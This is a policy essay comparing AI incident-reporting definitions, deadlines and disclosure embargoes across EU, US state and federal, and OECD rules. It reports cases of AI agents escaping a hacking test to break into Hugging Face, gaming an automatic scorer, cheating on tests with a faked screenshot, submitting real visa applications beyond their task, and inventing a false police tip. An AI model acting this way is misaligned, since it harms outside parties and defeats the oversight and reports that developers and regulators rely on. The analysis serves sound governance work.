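The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". As Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
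- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four are harms that have already happened, so near misses don't count.

Two duties use this definition. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which the EU considers a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must report to the EU's AI Office.

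Article 55 already applies. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but that date has almost certainly moved. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* notes that the first major amendment to the Act took effect in the summer of 2026.

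The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 interprets "indirectly" broadly. A provider must report even if its AI system gives a wrong medical analysis and the patient is harmed only after a doctor acts on it. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* adds that a malfunction can be as ordinary as a misclassification, a drop in accuracy or downtime, but it counts only if it leads to one of the four harms. Companies have complained that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, according to DLA Piper (2025).

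Developers of general-purpose models can also sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code adds another kind of event, a serious cybersecurity breach, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Commission's guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding.

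California's SB 53 uses a narrower term, "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists four kinds:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
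- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or the equivalent of certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

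This list excludes a great deal. If 60 people died because the chatbot that Tomas tested approved a dangerous combination of medicines, its developer would probably not have to report the deaths in California, because the list does not include bad medical advice.

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition of an incident. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York exempts academic institutions. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the state also requires a report whenever a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so developers there must report even if they aren't certain.

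The OECD's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, resembles the EU's but mostly leaves out the word "serious". It covers harm from developing AI as well as from using it, including violations of labour and intellectual property rights and harm to communities. It's meant to help countries compare incidents and doesn't require anyone to report them.

The newest definition doesn't require any harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and in doing so compromise limits the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in charge. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company. If an attacker used prompt injection to trick the agent into an action,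 the agencies treat that action as instructed, so it doesn't count.

A control near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

These practices are voluntary, though they include notifying the government. The White House has used stronger language. Its Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). That statement is not a law, and it's hard to comply with a duty to report "incidents" if nobody has defined the term.

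| Definition | Who must report | In force on December 5, 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Almost certainly postponed |
| EU serious incident, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes |
| Critical safety incident, California | Developers of frontier models | Yes |
| Critical safety incident, New York and Illinois | Developers of frontier models | From January 1, 2027 |
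| OECD incident | Nobody | Not a law |
| Control incident and near miss, NIST, NSA and CISA | Nobody | Voluntary |

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of these definitions, because almost everyone agrees that governments should have heard about it. The table applies each clause to the publicly known facts.

| Definition | Clause | Met? | Why |
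|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | No | Nobody was hurt |
| | Disruption of critical infrastructure | No | No such disruption is known |
| | Breach of fundamental rights | Probably not | No such breach is known |
| | Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable | A break-in is costly, but perhaps not "serious" harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Yes | The agents carried out a cyberattack |
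| California, New York, Illinois | Access to model weights causing death or injury | No | Nobody was hurt |
| | Harm from a catastrophic risk | No | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| | Loss of control causing death or injury | No | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| | Deception of the developer | Unclear | See below |
| OECD | Harm to health, infrastructure or rights | Probably not | As for the EU |
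| | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Probably | The harm need not be serious |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Control incident | Yes | The agents broke OpenAI's limits without instructions to do so |

Only California's version of the state definition was in force in July, and the answer under that version depends on the deception clause. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyze the clause in detail in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

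One requirement is that the models deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible, but the agents might instead have been using every available means to solve their task. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before METR found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer. This finding strengthens the case for deception, although a scorer measures success and isn't obviously a control.

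The behaviour must also have occurred outside a test designed to produce it. This condition is arguably met, because the agents were taking a test designed to measure their hacking skills on set tasks, not to see whether they would attack a real company.

Finally, the episode must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the break-in did limited financial damage and fell far short of mass casualties. One could reply that the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack, which are two of the three kinds of conduct the statute lists. But most improvements in a model's abilities increase risk to some extent, and the law doesn't specify how large an increase is "material".

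Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably did not require a report. California officials agreed that the incident fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is convincing. They argue that reports exist to help the government work out whether a risk has increased, so a company shouldn't have to establish this before it needs to report.

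The EU question is more disputed. Fischer and Presta cite an article in *Lawfare*, a legal publication, for the view that the Act's definition arguably wouldn't cover the attack. But that article, by Bastians and Herbosch (2026), *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, presents the incident as reportable and warns that future ones may not be. (Arnold and Llerena's article also appeared in *Lawfare*, but its legal test concerns the American states.)

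Commentators also disagree about whether the Act applied at all. It exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, therefore concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules. But the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, and MLex (2026) reports that it's unclear how the Act treats a model that escapes a supposedly contained test. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases.

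It would be odd if the exemption covered an escape. The exemption spares companies from regulation while their experiments affect only themselves, but this escape affected Hugging Face, which was not part of the experiment. The Commission could settle the question by stating that the exemption does not cover escapes.

OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. It also filed a report on the German wiki, where the legal duty was even less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that when a model misbehaves without causing concrete harm, there is no obvious reporting deadline. Yet OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems", as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Because the definition is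 so unclear, the company largely decides for itself what to report, even though reporting is compulsory.

### Near misses and events inside the company

Near misses and events during internal testing are separate gaps in the law, though people often treat them as one. California's law doesn't exclude internal events. The state's reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models. When a developer doesn't have to report an event in California, the main reason is that nobody was badly hurt. Under EU law, the reason might instead be that the model was not on the market.

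GovAI recommends closing both gaps by making near misses reportable and including incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The events before the Hugging Face break-in support this. OpenAI's staff found on July 5 that the agents had taken over an internal server, which was already a control incident under the NIST, NSA and CISA definition. A reporting duty based on that definition would have applied six days before the agents first got into Hugging Face. A report might not have prevented the break-in, because someone would have had to read it and act within six days, but the state laws probably didn't require one at all.

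Arnold and Llerena would also extend reporting to internal models, which are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. They would require reports of whatever is most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. This is a sensible aim but a poor legal test, because a company can't easily know what would surprise a regulator. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency set the details in rules and revise them as events become familiar.

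*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a neater test. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident. If OpenAI had claimed that its agents couldn't reach the internet, for instance, it would have had to report the first time they did. But the developer only has to write the case before public release, so an unreleased model might not have one. The proposal also shares a weakness with the model cards at DEF CON, since a developer that claims less has less to report.

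### Would a broad definition produce too many reports?

The main objection to broad definitions is that a body would receive too many trivial reports to handle. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, compares the problem to one faced by a company's security team. A narrow definition makes the team miss attacks, a broad one creates unnecessary work, and a complicated one delays the response while people argue about whether it applies.

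AI agents break rules often enough to make over-reporting a real concern. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR report that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. In one case, a model asked to update a web app instead took a screenshot of a fake version. This arguably violated an implied limit on the task, but few people would want a government official to investigate it.

Suppose a developer runs a billion agent tasks a year and one in a million involves a control incident. That makes 1,000 reports. If each takes half a working day to assess, two or three analysts could handle them. If near misses are 100 times as common, reporting them too would add 100,000 reports and require more than 200 more analysts for this one developer. These rates are invented, but they show that analysts may be able to assess every control incident individually even if they cannot assess every near miss.

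Developers could solve this by reporting control incidents individually and sending a regular table that counts near misses by type. The EU's Code already allows companies to group similar incidents, and calls for "individual or aggregate data on near misses" when they may be connected to a serious incident. Arnold and Llerena also suggest periodic reports, which companies could anonymise and combine.

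The developer would still decide which events go in the table and might put a serious one there by mistake or on purpose. A competent body could check by asking for the full records of a random sample. If the developer had misclassified 2% of its near misses, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 87% of the time.

The word "significant" in the definition of a control incident also needs to be clarified. Hoefer writes that Claude was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the visa application form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted applications there. Nobody had told it to do that, so whether this was a control incident depends on whether 20 incomplete applications, none of which the government processed, are significant. The false tip to Philadelphia police arguably had worse effects, but a lawyer could say it was not a control incident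 because the model was following Anthropic's instructions to invent tasks.

NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to write their own criteria and severity scores, and list a scoring system as future work. Until a shared one exists, each company will decide for itself what to report. Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has settled whether repeated failures are one incident or many. The visa applications could be one incident or 20, so incident counts mean little unless everyone counts the same way.

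### Flaws that have not yet caused harm

None of these definitions requires a developer to report a flaw merely because it exists. For example, when Anthropic discovered that it had left its bioweapon filters off for contractors, nobody was known to have been harmed and no model had broken its limits.

A general duty to report flaws would be unworkable because there are so many, and most are better suited to coordinated disclosure. But the case for compulsory reporting is strong when a developer discovers that a major safeguard it has publicly relied on doesn't work. Such failures should be fairly rare, and they mean the public has been relying on a false statement. Arnold and Llerena's category of safety failures would include them.

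### Open models and smaller developers

Under the state laws, who must report depends mainly on how much computing power went into training a model. This spares small companies, which was one of the California legislature's stated aims, but it may also exempt a dangerous model that took little computing power to train. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device.

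Matias and Zhang would instead judge risk by how independently an AI system acts, where people use it and what tools it can operate. They also argue that reporting should cover everyone who supplies or deploys a system, because anyone can download an open-weight model and its developer can't see what happens on other people's machines.

The developer often won't know about an incident. But extending the full reporting duty to everyone who deploys an agent would bring in a vast number of small businesses, many of which couldn't tell a control incident from a software bug. A reasonable compromise would require deployers to report only serious harm and to pass everything else to whoever supplied the model or the agent software. The companies that train the most powerful models would keep the full duty.

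California encourages but does not require reports about models below its threshold. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so it could change who must report without addressing the problem that the Hugging Face case exposed.

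### Discrimination and other everyday harms

The EU and the OECD include violations of rights, but the American states do not. The Commission's draft guidance gives two examples: a bank that refuses a loan because of a flawed AI assessment, and a hiring system that disadvantages qualified applicants. But according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), only significant, large-scale interference with rights would be reportable, so one unfair rejection would not be enough.

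That limit is understandable, but it reveals a problem with using incident reports for this kind of harm. Suppose a hiring system rejects 60% of men and 66% of equally qualified women. An employer with 50 applicants of each sex would see 30 men and 33 women rejected, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. Neither the employer nor any of the women would have a reason to report an incident. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. The system's provider could combine results from many employers, so it may be the only company able to detect the discrimination, but it would have to look for it.

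A duty to report incidents does little about bias unless there is also a duty to test for it and report the results regularly. Regulators of employment and lending are better placed to judge those results than a body that specialises in escaped agents. Bias may harm far more people than any escaped agent has so far, so reporting rules should cover it even though it is hard to capture in incident reports.

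### What a report should contain

California's form has four fields: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. OpenAI could have completed the form for the Hugging Face break-in without mentioning the earlier alerts or the hundreds of agents involved.

The EU's Code lists nine items to report. Seven belong in the first report: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. The other two, a root cause analysis and any related patterns, can come later. If the company doesn't yet know something, it must say so, but it doesn't have to delay the report until it finds out.

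Arnold and Llerena add questions that would help outsiders judge how worrying an event is. They ask how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the model had, and how its safeguards differed from those of public models. They also ask whether there were earlier warnings, and when and how the company intends to restart. If a full report would interfere with stopping the harm, they would accept a simple notice first.

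The table combines these proposals into one possible form.

| What the report should cover | When | Evidence to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, model and version | First notice | Times and identifiers of the agents' runs |
| Who was affected, whether they know, and whether harm continues | First notice | Network records and messages to those affected |
| What happened, as far as the company knows | First notice, with corrections later | Transcripts, reasoning, commands and files |
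| What the company has done and what others should do | First notice | Records of every change to the system |
| Instructions, incentives and safeguards | Follow-up | Prompts, scoring software, filter settings and permissions |
| Cause | Follow-up | A copy of the model and its test environment |
| Earlier warnings and similar events | Follow-up | Alerts, and who decided what to do about them |
| Conditions for restarting | Follow-up | Test results and approvals |

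OpenAI kept Australia waiting for a full account of the Medicare breach, which a form in two stages would have made unnecessary.

Sidhu and colleagues divide the evidence into technical records, which show what an agent did, and organisational records, which show who approved its permissions or dismissed an alert. A company may be less eager to keep the organisational records. Without them, an investigator could explain how the agents escaped but not why nobody stopped them.

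Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators. An investigator therefore needs records that the agent could not edit, not just the model's own explanation.

Repairs can also destroy evidence. The EU's draft guidance would require a provider to tell the authorities before altering a system during an investigation if the change could affect the analysis. This requirement shouldn't prevent a company from shutting down a dangerous agent, but the company should save a copy of the model and its settings before changing them.

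The Code requires companies to keep their documentation for at least five years, but EU law allows some operators to delete raw logs, which are much bulkier, after six months. In the known cases from 2026, developers seem to have found the problem within six months. This is weak evidence that six months is long enough, because an incident whose logs had already been deleted would be unlikely to become known. GovAI wants regulators to specify which data developers must preserve. It also wants more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, which would help victims such as the Philadelphia police file their own reports. In the United States, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed evidence collection as future work in November.

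Keeping more logs also means keeping more of users' private conversations. A company could limit the privacy risk by storing most logs for a short time and securely preserving, with restricted access, those connected to an incident or a near miss. The competent body would receive a description of the preserved logs with the first notice and could request them if it decided to investigate.

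## How should deadlines be set?

Hoefer uses the false tip to Philadelphia police to argue that an incident involves at least three separate delays. Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip and less than three weeks to report it. A deadline therefore has to specify which delay it limits and what event starts the count.

| Clock | What starts it | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The event happens | Someone at the developer recognises it |
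| Notice to those affected | The developer knows whom to contact | They receive a usable warning |
| Notice to an authority | The developer learns of the incident | The authority receives a first report |
| Publication | The developer or a coordinator receives a report | The public can read about it |

### From event to detection

A law can require companies to look for reportable events, since they cannot meet a deadline for an event they don't know about. Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers monitor their systems in layers. Fast automatic filters check conversations as they happen, slower programs examine whatever the filters flag, and developers periodically review stored logs for failures that the filters missed. The time between reviews limits how soon a company can find those failures.

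Suppose a developer reviews its agents' logs every 30 days and each review catches half of the incidents still hidden there. An incident waits an average of 15 days for its first review and 45 days for the review that catches it. With weekly reviews, the average time to detection falls to 10.5 days. These figures assume that each review is equally likely to catch an incident that earlier reviews missed, but a program that overlooks some odd behaviour once will probably overlook it again. A competent body should therefore check how well the reviews work as well as how often they happen. It could plant records of invented incidents in the logs and count how many the developer finds.

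The law also has to specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. At OpenAI, staff knew that agents had taken over an internal server before the company's leaders understood what the agents were doing. If the clock starts when senior managers decide that an event is an incident, they can postpone the deadline by postponing the decision. It would be better to start the clock when any employee confirms the facts that make an event reportable, even if the employee doesn't call it an incident. An automatic alert alone shouldn't start the clock, because many alerts are false.

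### From detection to notice

The people affected by an incident should usually be told first, since they can change passwords, repair a website or discard a false tip. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it learned of its agents' role, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. An authority can often be told slightly later, unless it needs to warn others who are still in danger.

The legal time limits are mostly for reporting to authorities, and when each one starts depends on what the company knows. The table includes limits for the EU's AI Act and California, taken from Sidhu and colleagues, and for the Code of Practice, taken from act legal.

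| Rule | Event | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (almost certainly postponed) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | |
| | Death | 10 days | |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days | |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | For all four kinds of event, updates every 4 weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
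| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | |
| | Death | 10 days | |
| | Other serious harm | 15 days | |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | |
| | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours | Fuller notice within 72 hours; final report within 14 days of a fix or other protection |
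| | Severe incident | 24 hours | Fuller notice within 72 hours; final report a month later |

A company has ten days to report a death but only two to report a failure of critical infrastructure, possibly because a failing power grid needs an immediate response. But a faulty medical system that has killed one patient may soon kill another. California's 24-hour rule is better in this respect because it depends on whether people are still in danger.

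California's 15-day limit will soon matter less. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition of an incident, so from January a developer that operates in all three states will have to report within 72 hours.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without "undue delay", but it sets no fixed deadline. The Code of Practice sets one, but signing it is voluntary. Under the Code, a company in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face break-in would have had five days, until July 25, to send its first report. Without that deadline, it could have argued about what delay was "undue".

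Vague deadlines are common. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and 19 countries, excluding the United States and China, and found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident reporting. Only six set a specific time limit. Two are Indian cybersecurity guidelines with a six-hour limit, one is a 72-hour rule for Brazilian courts, and three come from the EU. The remaining 21 use words such as "promptly", adopt the timing of an older scheme, leave the deadline to future rules or don't mention one.

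Nineteen of the 27 also state no consequence for failing to report, and only three have both a period and a consequence. Even without a stated period, a regulator could surely call a six-month delay undue, so Schwab and colleagues go slightly too far when they argue that such a duty can never be breached. But the regulator would have to prove undue delay case by case, whereas missing a 72-hour limit is a clear breach.

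One event can also trigger several deadlines. Adjudon's *Multi-Clock Incidents*, a page by a seller of compliance software, describes an AI incident at a German bank with five EU deadlines. They range from four hours under financial rules to 72 hours under data protection law, and the AI Act allows two days. Each report goes to a different regulator in a different format. The bank's staff could spend the first day filling in forms instead of stopping the harm. A single short notice, which the first recipient forwards to the others, would allow an early deadline without this burden.

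The Cyber Resilience Act's staged deadlines are a good model for AI incidents because they set a separate, early deadline for a short first notice. If a 72-hour deadline had started when OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach, Australia would have heard about it by August 15 instead of September 10.

### How long a flaw may stay secret

CERT/CC has had a standard embargo since 2000, when it decided to publish every new vulnerability within 45 days, with or without a patch (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*).

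CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day limit but allows exceptions. CERT/CC will publish early if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and will extend the embargo if a repair requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. Before publication, it may share the details with trusted experts and critical infrastructure operators that it believes are at risk.

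The policy counts the 45 days from the initial report, while CERT/CC's guidance for vendors counts them from its first attempt to contact the vendor. The difference hardly matters if CERT/CC forwards the report the same day, but a coordinator for AI might first have to test ten companies' models, which could put the two dates a week apart.

CERT/CC says it publishes unfixed vulnerabilities because finders will otherwise publish them on their own, often with a working attack, to force the vendor to act. It opposes a standard limit shorter than 45 days because 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet.

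Other organisations allow more time. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a security company, gives vendors 120 days. The best-known limit is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown vulnerabilities. Project Zero (2019) explained that it could not know whether an attacker had already found the same bug, but that attackers did so often enough to justify a deadline.

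From 2021, Project Zero also gave users time to install patches. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero published the vulnerability's details 30 days after the patch, so a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77. A vendor that was nearly finished on day 90 could ask for 14 more days. If attackers were already exploiting the vulnerability, the vendor had only seven days to release a patch.

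### AI and the 90-day custom

Project Zero abandoned this policy on November 13, 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that it would publish vulnerabilities 90 days after reporting them, fixed or not. This period will fall to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Exceptions remain for vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting or that are already public, for vendors that ask for earlier publication, and for rare cases such as serious hardware flaws.

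The change was made because attackers can use language models to find the same vulnerabilities as defenders, so vulnerabilities are less likely to stay secret. Attackers can also compare a program before and after a patch and work out almost immediately what the patch fixed. Silvanovich therefore considers the extra 30 days useless, and even harmful if users think they are safe because nobody has published the details.

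Project Zero also now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Its staff often had to contact a vendor several times to agree on whether a bug had been patched. A fixed date doesn't require that agreement, so software can apply it automatically.

For now, the new rule is stricter for some vendors and more lenient for others. A vendor that patches on day 83 loses 23 days of secrecy, because the details come out on day 90 instead of day 113. But one that patches on day 47 gains 13 days. The rule will become much stricter when the limit falls to 30 days.

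Three days after Google's announcement, Anthropic shortened its deadlines for vulnerabilities it finds in other people's software. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), vendors will have 30 days for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for others, instead of 90, for reports made on or after January 1, 2027. If a vendor doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. The limit for vulnerabilities under attack stays at seven days.

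More frequent rediscovery calls for a shorter embargo. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that someone else finds a vulnerability. It then has about a 40% chance of staying secret for 90 days. If the daily chance triples to 3%, it has the same chance of staying secret for only 30 days. These rates are invented, and Anthropic reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising but gives no figures. On this reasoning, though, a threefold increase would justify roughly the cut both companies are making.

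The two companies disagree about what to do after a patch. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before sharing full technical details, down from 45. The wait probably gives some protection against attackers who can copy a published method but would not bother to study a patch. Neither policy's reasoning applies to a chatbot on a developer's own servers, because users have nothing to install and attackers have no patch to study.

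Anthropic also acknowledged that some serious vulnerabilities it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, contrary to its own policy. It gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but it shows that a finder's deadline holds only if the finder enforces it. An outside body could at least keep a public list of overdue reports.

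Project Zero has tried a similar approach. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which it would name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline about a week after reporting a vulnerability. Users could then see that a vendor had a problem to fix, without learning what it was. Notices about AI flaws should be equally brief, because even a description such as "a chatbot can be talked into revealing medical records" might give an attacker all the help they need.

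### When does a deadline reduce harm?

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modeled this choice mathematically in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a public-spirited planner, such as CERT/CC, decides how long to keep a vulnerability secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Left alone, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, partly because it pays for the patch while its customers suffer much of the damage. The planner can shorten the embargo to make delay more costly for the vendor, which sometimes leads the vendor to release the patch on the day of disclosure.

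A much simpler version shows what is at stake. Let a secret flaw do 1 unit of damage a day, because a few attackers may know about it, and let a public unfixed flaw do 10. If the fix arrives before the deadline, the total damage is

days until the fix × 1.

If the fix arrives later, the total is

days until the deadline × 1 + days from the deadline to the fix × 10.

Suppose each day a flaw stays unfixed adds 1 to the loss while the flaw is secret and 10 once it is public. If the developer would fix the flaw on day 60 without a deadline, the loss is 60. A 45-day deadline lowers the loss to 40 if it makes the developer finish on day 40. But if the developer still needs until day 60, the flaw is secret for 45 days and public for 15, and the loss rises to 45 + 150 = 195.

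The deadline therefore reduces harm by 20 if it works and increases it by 135 if it fails. To reduce harm on average, it must work at least 87% of the time, which is a demanding standard. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found evidence that publication speeds up patching, but this does not show that a threat to publish works that often.

Now suppose AI makes rediscovery so common that a secret flaw does 5 units of damage a day. Waiting until day 60 results in 300 units of damage. A fix on day 40 limits the damage to 200, while a missed deadline raises it to 225 + 150 = 375. The deadline now needs to work only 43% of the time, because publishing a flaw does less additional harm when attackers are likely to know about it already.

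Silvanovich opposes using severity to set deadlines because severity affects how much damage an attack does, not how likely attackers are to discover the flaw. Anthropic, however, gives vendors less time for serious vulnerabilities. In the example, if the flaw were 100 times as severe, both daily costs would rise a hundredfold, and the deadline would still have to work 87% of the time. So Silvanovich is right that severity alone doesn't change the balance between secrecy and publication. But it does change how much a developer should spend on a quick fix, and engineers can use shorter deadlines for serious flaws to decide what to repair first.

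### When users can protect themselves

Publication can also reduce harm directly, by letting users take precautions. Tomas's chatbot approves a dangerous combination of medicines, and an embargo would protect no one from this flaw because no attacker is involved. If the flaw does 1 unit of damage a day while it is secret, and a warning leads 80% of users to ask a pharmacist instead, the damage falls to 0.2 units a day. Over the 60 days before a fix, a warning on the first day would reduce the total damage from 60 units to 12.

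Publication needs more justification when attackers could use the information. If a flaw does 1 unit of damage a day while secret and 10 once public, immediate publication is better only if users' precautions prevent more than 90% of the damage the public flaw would otherwise do. A hospital with a good IT department might switch off a vulnerable agent within an hour, while a small clinic might never read the warning.

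Arora, Telang and Xu found that the possibility of such workarounds gives the planner a reason to shorten the embargo but can also increase the total harm, because users who can protect themselves make things worse for those who can't. A body that published early for the hospital's sake, for example, would leave the clinic exposed.

### Flaws with no complete fix

An embargo that ends only when the repair is complete could last forever for many AI flaws. Suppose a developer installs a filter on day 40 that stops 90% of attacks. The remaining flaw does 0.1 units of damage a day if it stays secret and 1 unit a day if the attack becomes public. Over the next year, that adds up to about 37 units with secrecy and 365 with publication. Under the simple model, permanent secrecy is therefore better, even though the developer has given up on a complete fix and users don't know it.

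The body can solve this problem by publishing the warning and the attack separately. It could tell the public what the system does wrong, how often it still happens and what precautions to take, while withholding the exact prompts. If the warning prevented half of the remaining damage and gave attackers no useful help, the year's loss would fall from about 37 to 18. A hospital would also learn from the warning that the filter is imperfect, which it needs to know before giving the system access to patient records.

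Withholding attack prompts makes sense only while they are hard to find. Participants at DEF CON mass-produced jailbreaks within a day, so many attacks on chatbots will not stay secret for long, even if a coordinator withholds the prompts.

### The case against fixed deadlines

Some repairs take longer than others, so a single deadline will not suit them all. If a developer working as fast as it can will finish on day 50, publishing the flaw on day 45 raises the loss in the first example from 50 to 95. The earlier date does not speed up the repair, and the developer's users bear the added loss.

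Silvanovich describes related objections that vendors raised when Project Zero consulted them. They warned that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users while companies were still improving their repair processes. They also warned that vendors might fix a minor bug with a deadline before a worse bug without one, and that a vendor might stop trying if it knew it could not meet a deadline. Project Zero responded by shortening its deadline in steps, which addresses the first concern but only partly addresses the second.

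Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, argues more broadly that the speed of AI can't override the need for a process based on people and trust (Fox, 2026, *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*). AI helps find vulnerabilities much faster than it helps a volunteer test a repair on every system that uses the code. Anthropic partly accepts this point. It offers patches where it can, agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many reports, and doesn't apply the new timelines to findings that no person has reviewed.

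A rushed fix may also be a bad one. An AI developer with three days left before the deadline might block every question about medicines, including those whose answers keep people safe. But Arora, Telang and Xu found that a longer embargo does not always produce a better patch.

Fixed deadlines work worst when several developers share a flaw. If each of ten developers has a 90% chance of fixing it by the deadline, and their chances are independent, all ten will meet the deadline only 35% of the time. A coordinator that never grants extensions would therefore usually publish the flaw before at least one developer had fixed it, which would expose that developer's users. But if the coordinator always waited for every fix, the slowest developer would determine the publication date.

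These are strong arguments against a deadline with no exceptions, but they don't justify letting the developer set the date, since it has the most to gain from delay. An independent body also couldn't negotiate every deadline if the number of reports keeps growing. A default deadline, with extensions for developers that can justify them, would let its staff focus on the difficult cases.

### A possible schedule

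Most of the numbers in the following schedule for flaws come from CERT/CC and Anthropic. A warning describes the problem and the precautions, while the technical details would let someone reproduce the problem.

| Type of flaw | Warning | Technical details |
|---|---|---|
| Causes harm without an attacker, and users can protect themselves | As soon as the body confirms it, normally within 7 days | With the warning |
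| Attackers are already exploiting it | Within 7 days | Once protection is in place, or on day 30 |
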